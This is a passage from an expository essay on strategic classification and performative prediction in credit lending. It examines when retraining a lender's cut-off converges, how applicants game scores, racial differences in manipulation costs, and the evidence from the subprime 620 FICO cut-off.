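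The smoothness of the lender's risk is a further question, and it depends on which risk one means. Suppose the chance of repayment equals the true score, and the lender wants as few wrong decisions as possible. With honest applicants it would set the cut-off at 0.5. With best-responding applicants, a cut-off of θ admits everyone whose true score is at least θ − 0.2. For cut-offs of 0.2 or more, the performative risk, which here is the share of wrong decisions after everyone has responded, is

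PR(θ) = 0.25 + (θ − 0.7)².

This is a smooth curve with its minimum at 0.7.

A lender that refits, however, compares new cut-offs on data that applicants produced in response to the old one. Perdomo and colleagues call a new cut-off's error on these data the decoupled risk. If the old cut-off was 0.65, the spike at 0.65 contains a fifth of the applicants, and on average 55 per cent of them repay. A new cut-off just above 0.65 would reject all of them, and the error on these data would jump by 2 percentage points.

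Jagadeesan and colleagues call a response aggregately smooth if nothing like this happens: the decoupled risk must have a derivative with respect to the new cut-off, and that derivative must vary continuously with both the old and the new one. With a single score, it is enough that the densities of good and bad borrowers are continuous in the score and, at each score, continuous in the cut-off. The main guarantees rest on different kinds of smoothness:

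| Guarantee | Condition on the response | Condition on the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining converges | Sensitivity in earth mover's distance, with ε small enough | Smooth and strongly convex |
| A stable model exists | Sensitivity with any finite ε | Convex and continuous |
| A locally stable rule exists | Aggregate smoothness | Counts wrong decisions |
| Sampling individual responses reveals a nearly optimal cut-off | D(θ) moves no more in total variation than θ does | Counts wrong decisions |
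| A stable random mixture of models exists | None | Convex and bounded |

The example meets only the sensitivity conditions, and those guarantees don't apply to a lender that measures its loss by counting wrong decisions. Its loss on an applicant jumps from 0 to 1 when the cut-off passes her score, so the loss is neither continuous nor convex. The guarantees could apply to the same lender when it fits a model of repayment probabilities, but not when it tunes the cut-off.

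### A cost that breaks sensitivity

Sensitivity can fail even if starting points are evenly spread. Jagadeesan and colleagues illustrate this with uniform scores between 0 and 1 and a cost of |x² − x′²|. At a cut-off of 1, the cost for a person at 0 is exactly 1, just low enough to make crossing worthwhile, so everyone reports 1. At a cut-off of 1 + h, the cost for a person at x is (1 + h)² − x². This is more than 1 for anyone below √(2h + h²), so they don't cross.

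For h = 0.01 that limit is 0.14, so 14 per cent of people give up and return to their true scores. The earth mover's distance is then also about 0.14, or 14 times the change in the cut-off. For h = 0.0001 the distance is about 0.014, or 141 times the change. As h shrinks, the distance goes to zero but its ratio to h grows without bound, so no finite ε is large enough.

People near zero cause the problem. The first steps up from zero take almost no effort, so a person at 0.1 needs only 0.01 less effort to reach a given cut-off than a person at 0, and both give up at nearly the same cut-off. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove more generally that if the effort is at most proportional to the distance moved, sensitivity fails whenever the share of people who give up, per unit of change in the cut-off, has no upper limit.

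Their printed example needs a small correction because it allows only cut-offs between 0 and 1. In that range, crossing is worthwhile for everyone and the response is sensitive with ε = 1. The failure appears only if the lender can set a cut-off above 1, as their proof allows.

### When a few applicants never respond

If every applicant best-responds, stable cut-offs exist. In the uniform example they run from 0.6 to 0.7. Below 0.6, the people in the spike repay less than half the time on average, so the lender wants to raise the cut-off to just above them. Above 0.7, the lender wants to lower it, because it sees that it is rejecting people with honest scores over 0.5. In between, no other cut-off does better on the current data. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* proves under fairly general conditions that the stable cut-offs form an interval, with the lender's optimal cut-off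 at the top.

Now suppose that a tenth of applicants, chosen at random, never change their scores, perhaps because they don't know about the cut-off or don't care. At a cut-off of 0.6, the gap is no longer empty, and everyone in it has an unaltered score. Those between 0.5 and 0.6 are more likely than not to repay, and the lender can accept them by lowering the cut-off to 0.5. On the current data this admits nobody else, because all the gamers are at 0.6. So 0.6 is not stable, and the same reasoning rules out every cut-off above 0.5. At 0.5 or below, the spike consists mostly of bad risks, so the lender raises the cut-off. Jagadeesan and colleagues' Proposition 2 shows more generally that if the share of people who never respond is strictly between 0 and 1, no stable cut-off exists, not even a locally stable one.

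Suppose the lender sets its cut-off in steps of 0.01 and starts at 0.50. It finds too many bad borrowers in the spike and moves to 0.51, but the gamers follow, so it keeps raising the cut-off. After ten refits it reaches 0.60, where people in the spike repay half the time and rejecting them no longer helps. At the next refit the lender returns to 0.50 to pick up the honest applicants, and the cycle repeats. In general, retraining cycles between the cut-off that would be best for honest applicants and a higher one. The higher cut-off gets lower as the share of non-responders grows.

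With a cut-off of 0.60, the lender gets 26.0 per cent of decisions wrong. From its data, the lender would expect a cut-off of 0.50 to reduce this to 25.9 per cent, but the error rate rises to 28.6 per cent once applicants have responded to the lower cut-off.

This population's sensitivity is lower than before, at ε = 0.36, because a tenth of the people don't move. Jagadeesan and colleagues use the same kind of case, with uniform scores, linear costs and some non-responders, to show that sensitivity doesn't guarantee a stable rule when the lender's loss is the number of wrong decisions. They simulated 100,000 people, half of them good risks with scores centred on 1 and half bad risks with scores centred on 0. With retraining, the rule settled when everyone best-responded but swung widely when even a very small share did not.

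It is less clear how much this matters to a real lender. An improvement of a tenth of a percentage point is hard to tell from chance without tens of thousands of cases. The lender would also have to know that people between 0.5 and 0.6 would have repaid, which it can't observe because its cut-off of 0.6 has excluded them all.

### Applicants who misjudge the cut-off

Jagadeesan and colleagues propose a different model of the applicant, called noisy response. Each applicant believes that the cut-off is θ + η, where η is a random error from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and responds optimally to that belief. The error can represent misunderstanding, secrecy or poor control over one's own score. They add the error to the cut-off the applicant aims for because an error in the final score could make people spend more than acceptance is worth.

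In the uniform example with a cut-off of 0.6 and σ = 0.05, an applicant at 0.50 who believes the cut-off is 0.57 raises her score to 0.57, and the lender rejects her. If she believes it is 0.65, she qualifies but raises her score more than she needed to. An applicant at 0.42 who believes it is 0.65 gives up, although she could have reached 0.6.

The gap becomes a dip, where the density falls to about 0.14 of its normal level near 0.47, and the spike becomes a hump, where it rises to a little over twice its normal level near 0.61. With σ = 0.2, the density stays within 12 per cent of its original level everywhere between 0 and 1. Yet about a fifth of applicants still change their scores, nearly as many as when everyone knew the cut-off. A smooth histogram of scores therefore doesn't show that few people are gaming.

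For any σ above zero, D(θ) now also moves continuously in total variation, by at most |θ − θ′|/(2σ). With a single score and a cut-off, noisy response is aggregately smooth, which guarantees that a locally stable cut-off exists. If the lender's error on honest applicants is smooth, aggregate smoothness also holds after adding any share of people who never respond, so the problem in Proposition 2 goes away.

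The theorem guarantees only a locally stable cut-off. This may be one where small changes make no first-order difference to the lender's error, and a full refit could still find a better cut-off far from it. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that retraining will reach a stable cut-off, although the swings in the simulation were much smaller with noisy applicants. Jagadeesan and colleagues add that for smooth, strongly convex losses, it readily follows that retraining converges. But the retraining theorem needs a small ε, and their bound on the response grows as 1/σ, so the retraining theorem guarantees nothing for slightly noisy applicants.

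It would also be hard to confirm the model from lenders' data. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that some combination of individual behaviours can produce any D(θ), as long as the overall share of good borrowers stays the same. A smooth D(θ) is therefore compatible with noisy gaming, no gaming and much else. They suggest that a lender could instead ask a sample of applicants where they think the cut-off is and estimate σ from the answers. But their bound on the harm from a wrong estimate is loose. With one feature, if the estimate of σ is 10 per cent too high, the bound guarantees only that the lender's error rate is no more than 46 percentage points above the best possible.

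### The burden on good applicants

*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* measures the social burden of a cut-off as the average cost of reaching it among people who would repay. The average counts people who already qualify at zero and people who would give up at the full cost of reaching the cut-off. Raising the cut-off never lowers this burden, which creates a trade-off with the lender's accuracy.

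Jagadeesan and colleagues show that the assumption of perfect best response leads to the heaviest burden in a broad class of models. The class includes every behaviour in which nobody spends more than acceptance is worth and nobody who qualifies would lose out if the lender lowered the cut-off. Under the first condition, nobody in the uniform example with a true score below 0.5 would reach 0.7. Raising the cut-off above 0.7 could therefore exclude only people who are more likely than not to repay, so the lender never needs to do it. The optimal cut-off is 0.7 under best response and 0.7 or lower under every other behaviour in the class.

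With the same repayment chances as before, the figures are as follows. The burden is in units of the value of acceptance.

| Applicants' behaviour | Lender's best cut-off | Social burden |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody responds | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| Everyone knows the cut-off exactly | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Noisy response, σ = 0.05 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| Noisy response, σ = 0.2 | 0.54 | 0.26 |

A lender that assumed applicants had perfect knowledge when σ was really 0.05 would set the cut-off at 0.70 instead of 0.58. This would increase the burden it imposes from 0.33 to 0.57 and raise its error rate by 1.4 percentage points.

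Much of this reduction comes from the model's questionable assumption that applicants make no allowance for being wrong about the cut-off. However small the noise, half of the applicants believe the cut-off is lower than it is, so about half of those for whom crossing is worthwhile fall short. The lender then has less to fear from gaming. As σ goes to zero, the best cut-off in the example approaches 0.60, although it is 0.70 when σ is exactly zero. Jagadeesan and colleagues describe perfect knowledge as the limit of small noise. This is true of the scores in earth mover's distance but not of the lender's decisions, which depend on whether people land just above or just below the cut-off. Real applicants who knew they might be slightly wrong would presumably aim a little higher to be safe.

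The social burden also leaves out wasted spending. It measures the least a good applicant would have to spend to qualify, but an applicant who responds noisily may spend more than that, or spend nearly as much and still be rejected. A lower burden under noisy response therefore doesn't mean that good applicants are better off.

### More than one feature

Proposition 1 holds for any number of features, as do the bound on total variation and the result that a locally stable rule exists under aggregate smoothness. But Proposition 2 assumes a single score with a cut-off, and so do the comparison of burdens and the proof that noisy response is aggregately smooth.

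*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* allows many features but assumes that the cost of changing them depends only on the likelihoods of repayment given the old and new features. Under that assumption, any rule is equivalent to a cut-off on the likelihood. The assumption is strong for credit gaming, because utilisation is much easier to change than the age of an account.

A score that uses several features can produce another kind of jump. Shrivastava and colleagues study applicants who change only the feature that gives the most points for its cost. Suppose that paying down a card and being added to somebody else's old account give the same points for their cost. If the lender shifts its weights slightly towards utilisation, all the applicants who game the score will pay down a card. If it shifts them slightly the other way, they will all get added to accounts instead. The lender's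 loss can jump too, because one change may make repayment more likely while the other doesn't.

Everyone switches at the same weights, so different starting scores don't smooth out this jump as they did with a single score. With d features, such ties occur along at most d(d − 1)/2 boundaries in the space of possible weights, or 45 for ten features. A lender whose weights stay away from these boundaries sees no jump of this kind. The boundaries are the same for everyone only because the model gives all applicants the same costs. If one person can easily borrow from a brother and another has a parent with an old credit card, they will switch at different weights, and the population's response will be more gradual.

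## Simulations on real credit records

Several research groups have simulated gaming on real credit records. They take applicants' initial data from the records and choose a formula for how applicants respond.

### The "Give Me Some Credit" simulation

Perdomo and colleagues used records of 18,357 borrowers, 45 per cent of whom had defaulted, from "Give Me Some Credit", a competition on the data-science site Kaggle. Each record has ten features, and the simulated applicants can change three of them: the share of their credit lines in use, the number of open credit lines and the number of real estate loans. The other features, such as age, stay fixed. Every change counts as gaming because it doesn't affect whether the applicant defaults.

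The lender fits a logistic regression, in which θ·x (the sum of the features times their coefficients) is the predicted log-odds of default. Applicants want this number to be low. An applicant who moves from x to x′ gets a benefit of −θ·x′ and pays a cost of ‖x′ − x‖²/(2ε), so a large ε makes gaming cheap. For the changeable features, which the subscript S marks, her net benefit is highest where its slope is zero:

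−θ_S − (x′_S − x_S)/ε = 0, which gives x′_S = x_S − εθ_S.

The features are measured in standard deviations. If the coefficient on utilisation were 0.5 and ε were 1, every applicant would report a utilisation half a standard deviation below her true one.

Under another model φ, the same applicant would report x_S − εφ_S. Every applicant's two reports are ε‖θ_S − φ_S‖ apart, so the population moves by at most ε‖θ − φ‖ in earth mover's distance. The ε in the cost function is therefore also the sensitivity of D(θ).

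### How the assumed benefit makes the response smooth

This result depends on applicants caring about the score itself. Suppose the vector of coefficients on the three changeable features, θ_S, has length 0.5, and ε is 1. Everyone's log-odds then fall by ε‖θ_S‖² = 0.25. The safest and the riskiest applicants make the same effort, so the ranking doesn't change, and a lender that accepted the best 40 per cent would accept the same people as before.

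If the records and the cost stay the same but applicants care only about approval, which is worth 0.5 to them, their behavior changes. Lowering the log-odds by g takes a move of at least 2g, which costs 2g², so applicants within 0.5 of the cut-off move exactly to it and nobody else moves. This produces the spike and the gap described in the previous section.

The formula also ignores what the features mean. It allows an applicant with no real estate loans to report a negative number of them.

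### Where retraining converged

Perdomo and colleagues tried ε values of 0.01, 1, 100 and 1,000, and treated the records as the whole population, so there was no sampling noise. They report that retraining converged within a few rounds for small ε and diverged when ε was too large. In a version with only two features, both changeable, retraining ended close to the optimal model when ε was small and oscillated when ε was large.

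The convergence theorem covers only one of the four values of ε tested, 0.01. With the penalty on large coefficients, γ is 1,000/18,357, or about 0.054, and β is at least 2, so the theorem requires ε to be below about 0.027. The simulations also included retraining by single gradient steps, for which the limit is below 0.007 and the theorem covers none of the four values. This retraining still converged for small ε, which suggests that the theorem's condition is stricter than necessary for this population.

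The largest values of ε can't describe real applicants. At ε = 100, if the coefficient on utilisation were 0.5, every applicant would lower their utilisation by 50 standard deviations.

Divergence in this simulation also depends on whether the lender's model has an unpenalized intercept, a constant added to everyone's log-odds and exempt from the penalty. All applicants shift by the same amount, so the differences between them stay the same. With such an intercept, the best refit cancels the shift by changing only the intercept and keeps every other coefficient. Applicants respond only to those other coefficients, so their response doesn't change, and a lender that starts from the original best fit needs only one refit, whatever ε is.

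Perdomo and colleagues' published objective penalises every parameter, so a refit can't cancel the shift without adding to the penalty. But the penalty in WhyNot, a Python package with a version of their simulator, leaves out the intercept, so retraining there should settle for any ε if the lender fits each model exactly. Whether retraining diverges can therefore depend on how the lender penalises or fits its model, even when applicants behave in the same way. WhyNot's programmers left a note in the code that they should add other kinds of applicant, potentially including some who don't best-respond.

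### Manipulation costs for Black and white borrowers

In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller, Dragan and Hardt used 301,536 real credit scores from TransUnion data that the Federal Reserve studied. They put the scores on a scale from 0 to 100 and assumed that raising a score by one point costs α, whatever the starting score. They then compared the social burden on Black and white borrowers, which is the average cost of reaching the cut-off among people who repay.

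With this cost, the burden on group g at a cut-off of τ is

α ∫₀^τ F_g(s) ds,

where F_g(s) is the share of the group's good borrowers who score s or less. Raising the cut-off by a point adds α to the cost of everybody below it. If half of the good Black borrowers and a quarter of the good white borrowers were below the cut-off (invented figures), one more point would add 0.5α to the first group's burden and 0.25α to the second's.

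In the real data, borrowers who repaid tended to have lower scores if they were Black than if they were white. At every score, the share of repaying borrowers at or below it was at least as high for Black borrowers as for white ones. The burden is therefore heavier on Black borrowers who repay, and the difference grows as the lender raises its cut-off (lenders typically require 58 on this scale for their best rates). Milli and colleagues also simulated a higher cost per point of score for Black borrowers, on the grounds that lower wages make it harder to pay down debt, and the difference then grew faster as the cut-off rose.

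The direction of this result is fairly secure, because it follows from the real score distributions for any α above zero. Its size is unknown, because the data don't measure how hard it is to raise a score by one point, whether it is harder for one group, or whether going from 20 to 21 is as hard as going from 57 to 58.

Nobody's score changes in this calculation, so the racial difference doesn't depend on people responding optimally. Milli and colleagues doubt that people do, which is partly why they prefer the social burden as a measure. Because the scores are fixed, the calculation also can't show how their distribution would change with the cut-off.

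Keswani and Celis (2022), in *Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification*, prove that the disadvantaged group may still face higher costs when a lender accepts the same share of each group, for instance because raising a score by one point costs its members more. They then limit the cost difference between groups when fitting the lender's decision rule. This lowered the minority group's costs in tests on the same credit scores and on a data set of incomes, though they too assumed what those costs were.

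### Neural networks and redrawn features

The convergence theorem doesn't cover neural networks, because their loss isn't convex in the parameters. Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, get around this by measuring how far apart two models are by their predictions. Write f and f′ for the predictions of two models, and p and p′ for the densities of the data that they produce. Their condition is

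∫ (p′ − p)²/p ≤ ε‖f − f′‖²,

where the right-hand side is ε times the average squared difference in predictions over the original population. The left-hand side is the χ² (chi-squared) divergence. It is infinite if the second model produces cases of a kind that never occur under the first.

That makes the condition very hard to meet when the lender uses a cut-off. The previous section's uniform example was sensitive in earth mover's distance despite its spike at the cut-off. In χ² divergence no finite ε is large enough, because changing the cut-off moves the spike to a value where there was none before. In return, the loss needs to be convex only in the predictions, and squared error meets this requirement even for a neural network.

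Mofakhami and colleagues ran their experiment on the Kaggle records with a small two-layer network. Their applicants respond as follows:

1. The network predicts a risk f between 0 and 1 − δ, where δ is a constant that the researchers choose.
2. With probability f + δ, the applicant is unsuccessful and replaces her changeable features with those of another applicant picked at random.
3. Otherwise she keeps her features. Her outcome stays the same in either case.

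The model of how applicants respond is based on social media users who reword a rejected post and try again. The response is smooth because the chance that an applicant redraws her features rises in step with the prediction. This is an odd model of gaming, since her new features may be worse than her old ones.

For neural networks, their theorem guarantees that retraining gets close to a stable model if 2(1 − δ)/δ is below 1, which means δ must be above two-thirds. They tried δ values of 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, and report that the results matched the theory, with retraining converging at 0.7 and 0.9. Retraining also converged at those two values with larger networks.

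But δ is also the lowest possible chance of redrawing, so the guarantee applies only if more than two-thirds of applicants redraw their features whatever the lender predicts. Suppose half of the applicants have a good set of changeable features and half have a bad one. With δ = 0.9, the network has the largest effect if it predicts 0 for the first half and 0.1 for the second, who then redraw with probabilities of 0.9 and 1. Afterwards 52.5 per cent of applicants have the good set, compared with 50 per cent if the network predicts the same value for everyone. With δ = 0.1, where the guarantee does not apply, the figure could reach 72.5 per cent.

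Mofakhami and colleagues acknowledge that people often react to decisions and not to the predictions behind them, but they leave that case, which is the usual one in lending, to future work. If a lender rejects everyone with a predicted risk above 10 per cent, it will approve an applicant when its model predicts 9.9 per cent for her and reject her when a very similar model predicts 10.1 per cent.

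### Recent work still assumes the response

*Performative Risk Control* (2025) reuses the Kaggle records with another assumed response. The credit experiment in *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) uses a different data set with 17 features, six of which (indicators of age and marital status) applicants can't change. It combines an assumed response with a second source of data that doesn't depend on the lender's model. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) draws 100,000 simulated people from the same score data that Milli and colleagues used, and joins the repayment rates at neighbouring scores with straight lines.

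In a lending example in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026), the population responds smoothly to the lender's cut-off, but there is no gaming. Scores stay fixed, and receiving a loan changes a person's chance of default by λ. When the lender moves the cut-off from θ to θ′, only people with scores between the two are affected. If the density of scores is never above B, the population changes by at most λB|θ − θ′| in total variation. With λ = 0.1 and B = 2, moving the cut-off by 0.01 changes the population by at most 0.002. This argument fails if applicants bunch at the cut-off, because a spike has no finite density. The response is therefore smooth partly because the example excludes bunching.

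No machine-learning study from 2025 or 2026 appears to estimate D(θ) from how borrowers actually reacted to a lender's model. The closest is an earlier field experiment in Kenya. A good estimate would be valuable because, as *Dissecting Performative Prediction* points out, anyone who knew D(θ) well enough to simulate it could train a nearly optimal model without testing any on real people. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) cites two 2025 studies as evidence that people's manipulation differs substantially from the usual rational model. It proposes a replacement that draws on prospect theory, a psychological account of how people weigh gains, losses and risks.

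### Testing algorithms and testing responses

Researchers choose how the simulated population responds, which helps them test algorithms. They can run a retraining method for thousands of rounds, compare its result with a stable model they have computed separately, and increase ε until the method fails. They can also compare methods on identical populations. For example, *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* proves that methods which also use data from earlier rounds converge on a broader class of problems, and researchers can use a simulation to check whether using the earlier data helps on data that resemble credit records.

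A simulation can't test how borrowers respond to a decision rule, however many real records it uses. The Kaggle file shows each borrower only once, so a researcher can simulate a uniform shift or a rush to the cut-off, and the data can't rule out either. The file may not even be a sound starting point. The simulations assume that borrowers hadn't gamed the recorded features, but lenders were already scoring people when these records were made, so some borrowers may have. If so, the file is already a sample from D(θ) for some unknown mixture of lenders' models. To tell a smooth response from a jump, researchers need records from the same market under at least two different rules.

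## What happens to score and loan data when lenders adopt a cut-off

The best-known real data in this debate are American credit scores from 2003. Lenders commonly required a score of 620 for prime-rate loans, on a scale from 300 to 850, according to Jagadeesan and colleagues. The distribution of scores appears continuous and covers the whole scale, whereas if borrowers were rational and fully informed, many should have scored exactly 620 and few just below it. Jagadeesan and colleagues treat this as evidence against the standard model, though a footnote adds that lenders may look at more than the score and may use different cut-offs.

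### Where the 2003 scores came from

Jagadeesan and colleagues took this example from *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016), which used the scores to compare definitions of fairness and did not study gaming. Hardt, Price and Srebro worked from summaries rather than individual records: for each of four racial groups, they had the distribution of scores, the share of people at each score who didn't default, and the size of the group. The summaries came from the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007), the study for which staff built the model with three scorecards.

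For that study, TransUnion supplied the records of 301,536 people, a random sample of everyone with a credit record on 30 June 2003. Later papers usually give that figure as the number of scores, but about a fifth of these people had no score, mostly because they had too few active accounts.

The Federal Reserve then converted the scores to percentile ranks, as it did with those from its own model, using straight-line interpolation within each five-point band. This conversion hides bunching. Suppose that 5 per cent of people had original scores from 600 to 619, and another 5 per cent had scores from 620 to 624. The second group is four times as dense as the first, but each fills one five-point band on the new scale, because every band holds 5 per cent of the population. Some unevenness within a band could survive the interpolation, but the Federal Reserve published the distributions as deciles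 and cumulative curves, which are too coarse to show it.

The curves for separate racial groups reveal little about bunching, even though they aren't flat. On a rank scale, a group's density at a given score is roughly its density on the original scale divided by the whole population's. If bunching doubled both densities at 620, their ratio would stay the same. A jump would appear only if one group bunched more than the others.

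Hardt, Price and Srebro nevertheless plot the scores from 300 to 850, and they don't explain how they converted ranks back to points. A conversion table could restore a spike at 620 only if the table itself contained one, so the smooth curve is almost no evidence for or against bunching. Milli and colleagues, who used the same data to compare the burden on Black and white borrowers, kept the scale from 0 to 100.

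The original scores would have been a weak test too, because the sample represents everybody with a credit record, and few of them were about to apply for a mortgage. Roughly 240,000 scores, spread evenly over the scale, would put about 440 people on each point. If one person in a hundred is preparing an application, and everyone in this group with a score from 610 to 619 raises it to 620, the count at 620 rises by about 44 and the count at each of the ten points below falls by about four. Chance makes the count at a single point vary by about 20 in either direction, so the spike would be easy to miss on a graph even if every applicant behaved as the standard model predicts.

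The scores are also TransRisk scores, which TransUnion designed to judge the risk on existing accounts, whereas the mortgage cut-off of 620 applies to FICO scores. A borrower who raised her FICO score to exactly 620 might have a TransRisk score of 607 or 631, so a spike in FICO scores at 620 would be spread out in the TransRisk data.

### Loans on either side of 620

In the mid-1990s, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, began warning lenders about borrowers with FICO scores below 620. Rating agencies and private investors adopted the same cut-off. In *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2007) checked the lending rules of several of the 50 largest subprime lenders, who served riskier borrowers, and found the 620 cut-off in nearly all of them.

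These lenders sold most of their loans to investment banks and other firms, which pooled them and sold shares in the pools to investors. This is called securitisation. Keys and colleagues wanted to know whether lenders check borrowers less carefully when they expect to sell the loan. They used more than a million home-purchase loans from 2001 to 2006, all of them securitised, and counted the loans at each score from 500 to 800. They then fitted

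N(s) = α + βT(s) + f(s) + T(s)g(s) + error,

where N(s) is the number of loans at score s, and T(s) is 1 at scores of 620 or more and 0 below. The functions f and g are flexible curves (seventh-degree polynomials) that equal zero at 620. The equation therefore fits one smooth curve to the counts below the cut-off and another to the counts above it, and β is the gap between them at 620.

The gap was large for loans with little or no documentation of the borrower's income. In 2001 it was 85 loans, or 73 per cent of the average of 117 loans per score. Over the six years this ratio ranged from 73 to 193 per cent and averaged about 110 per cent. Keys and colleagues also estimated the gap at every other score, as if the cut-off had been there, and the gap at 620 stood out clearly (p = 0.003). Fully documented loans had no gap at 620 but had one of similar size at 600, which the credit agencies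 treated as the lower limit for low-risk borrowers.

Borrowers just above and just below 620 got nearly the same terms. In 2005, for instance, the average interest rate on the low-documentation loans was 8.2 per cent, and it differed by only about 0.09 percentage points at the cut-off. But borrowers just above 620 defaulted more often, although a higher score should mean a lower risk. Among loans made in 2005, the default rate rose by 2.3 percentage points at the cut-off, against an average of 7.8 per cent. After Keys and colleagues allowed for the loan's terms and the borrower's neighbourhood, borrowers with scores from 620 to 624 were still about 10 to 25 per cent more likely to default than those with scores from 615 to 619.

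Their explanation is that lenders checked people below 620 more carefully. Investors priced loans on facts such as the score and the size of the deposit, so a lender that could easily sell a loan to a borrower at 621 gained little from investigating that borrower further. At 619, the lender was more likely to be left with the loan, so it had a reason to find out whether the borrower's job was secure. Defaults did not jump at the 600 cut-off for fully documented loans, where there was less to find out.

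### Whether borrowers could have caused the jump

Gaming could produce the same pattern. If risky borrowers at 612 raised their scores to 620, there would be more loans just above the cut-off, and more of them would default. In the following invented example, a lender accepts 30 per cent of applicants below 620 and 60 per cent of those at 620 or above. In the two right-hand columns, 40 per cent of the people with scores from 610 to 619 have raised their scores to between 620 and 624.

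| Score | Applicants, no gaming | Loans, no gaming | Applicants, some gaming | Loans, some gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 605–609 | 1,000 | 300 | 1,000 | 300 |
| 610–614 | 1,000 | 300 | 600 | 180 |
| 615–619 | 1,000 | 300 | 600 | 180 |
| 620–624 | 1,000 | 600 | 1,800 | 1,080 |
| 625–629 | 1,000 | 600 | 1,000 | 600 |

The number of loans jumps at a score of 620 with or without gaming. Without gaming, it stays at the new level above 620, while with gaming it peaks at the cut-off and then falls back. β measures only the height of the jump, so we can't tell from a large β whether there was gaming.

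A count of applicants would settle the matter, but Keys and colleagues had only loans. They assume that about as many potential borrowers have scores just above 620 as just below it, and support this with a graph of FICO scores in the whole population in 2004, which looks smooth. This graph is better evidence than the 2003 data because it shows the score that lenders used, but it still covers everybody, not just applicants. They also argue that the distribution is smooth because Fair Isaac, the company behind FICO, computes the scores with a smooth function. That doesn't follow, because scores from a smooth function can still bunch if people control its inputs.

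Their better evidence comes from two states that briefly made loans hard to sell. In October 2002 a Georgia law against abusive lending made whoever held an offending loan liable for unlimited punitive damages. Rating agencies became reluctant to rate pools that contained Georgia loans, and demand for these loans collapsed until the state softened the law in early 2003. New Jersey passed a similar law and relaxed it in 2004. While the laws were in force, the jump in the number of loans at 620 shrank by about 95 per cent, and it returned soon afterwards. During that period alone, loans just above 620 defaulted less often than loans just below it, as their scores would predict. The jump thus depended on whether lenders could sell the loans, which fits a change in lenders' behaviour better than a change in borrowers' scores.

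Keys and colleagues also use the timing to test for gaming. Fair Isaac says it takes three to six months to improve a score, yet the unusual defaults had returned among loans made within six months of the laws' reversal. They conclude that borrowers either didn't know about the laxer checks or couldn't change their scores fast enough to exploit them. This test is weak because six months is long enough even by Fair Isaac's estimate, and a borrower who pays down a card can see the effect within weeks.

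Keys and colleagues mention a more direct check only in a footnote. They followed the scores of another set of subprime borrowers after those borrowers received their loans. Someone who borrows from her brother to pay down a card should lose points again once she pays him back. Borrowers just above 620 were as likely to lose points within three months as borrowers just below. This is evidence against widespread temporary gaming aimed at this cut-off, but they give no figures, so we can't tell how much gaming the check would have detected. It would also miss lasting tricks, such as being added to a relative's old card account and staying on it.

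Economists disagree about why lenders adopted the rule. In *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, Bubb and Kaufman argue that lenders were following Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's guidelines in deciding which loans to make, rather than responding to how easily they could sell them. They find cut-offs where the number of loans and the default rate both jump but the share of loans that lenders sell does not. In that case, the jump in defaults is not evidence that securitisation made lenders careless. Keys and colleagues replied that Bubb and Kaufman should not have pooled loans sold to private investors with those sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The cause of the rule matters less here, because in both accounts the jump in the loan data comes from what lenders do at 620.

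### Why scores can stay smooth while loans jump

Borrowers can't aim accurately at a FICO cut-off. The formula is private, so a borrower at 612 may know that a lower card balance will help but not whether it will take her to 617 or 625. The new balance also doesn't count until her lender reports it, and by then something else on her record may have changed.

A borrower may not know which score a lender will use. Fair Isaac licenses its software to all three credit agencies, whose records on the same person can differ. The agencies also developed a competing score, VantageScore, and other scores exist for particular products such as car loans. Prosperity Now's *Credit Models Rank Risk Similarly but Differ in How Risk Is Segmented* reports on an analysis of about 44.7 million mortgages, in which the leading models put borrowers in a similar order but divided them into risk groups differently.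 A borrower could therefore be just above the cut-off on one score and just below it on another.

Cut-offs also differ. In the subprime data, the cut-off was 620 for borrowers with little documentation and 600 for those with full documentation, and smaller jumps appeared at other scores in later years. Borrowers aiming at several cut-offs would produce several small spikes instead of one large one, even if each borrower hit her target exactly.

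Crossing 620 was also worth less to borrowers than the standard model assumes. It improved their chance of getting a loan but did not guarantee one or make it cheaper. In the earlier example with uniform scores, approval was worth 1, and people would raise their scores by up to 0.2 to get it. If crossing the cut-off only increases the chance of approval from 30 to 60 per cent, crossing is worth 0.3, and people will raise their scores by at most 0.06. The spike then contains 6 per cent of applicants instead of 20.

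Lenders face none of these difficulties, because they know the score when they decide and can treat 619 and 620 as differently as they like. We should therefore expect loans to jump more sharply at a cut-off than scores do, even if a fair number of borrowers are gaming.

### A jump between scores and a jump between rules

The jump at 620 is a difference between people with neighbouring scores under the same rule. Like the spike and the gap in the earlier example, it does not necessarily mean that the data jump when the lender changes the rule.

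Suppose scores are uniform between 0 and 1, nobody games them, and the lender's file contains only the people it accepted, those with scores of at least θ. The density in the file jumps from zero to 1/(1 − θ) at the cut-off. If the lender raises the cut-off by a small amount h, the lowest score in the file rises by h, the highest stays at 1, and the rise shrinks linearly in between. The average rise is h/2, which is also the earth mover's distance between the old file and the new one. The scores in the file are therefore sensitive with ε = ½.

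The loan files also change continuously in total variation distance. When the cut-off rises from θ to θ + h, the new file loses the people with scores between those two values. They made up a share h/(1 − θ) of the old file, which is the total variation distance between the two files. It shrinks to zero with h as long as θ stays below 1, but with bunching the distance stayed above 0.2 however small the change. A cliff caused by selection is therefore much less of a problem for the theory than a spike caused by gaming, although both look like a jump on a graph of loans by score.

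Adding repayment to the file changes little. If the lender checks people below the cut-off more carefully, a small move in the cut-off changes the checks only for people whose scores fall between the old and new values. The data could still jump if a large share of applicants had exactly the same score, or if competitors or investors reacted abruptly to the move.

To find out whether a small change in the rule can cause an abrupt change in the data, a researcher would have to observe lenders moving a cut-off from, say, 620 to 622. The laws in Georgia and New Jersey were much more drastic. The jump at 620 nearly disappeared within months, which shows that lenders responded strongly, but a steep, continuous response could have looked the same.

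### Retraining on the loans that were made

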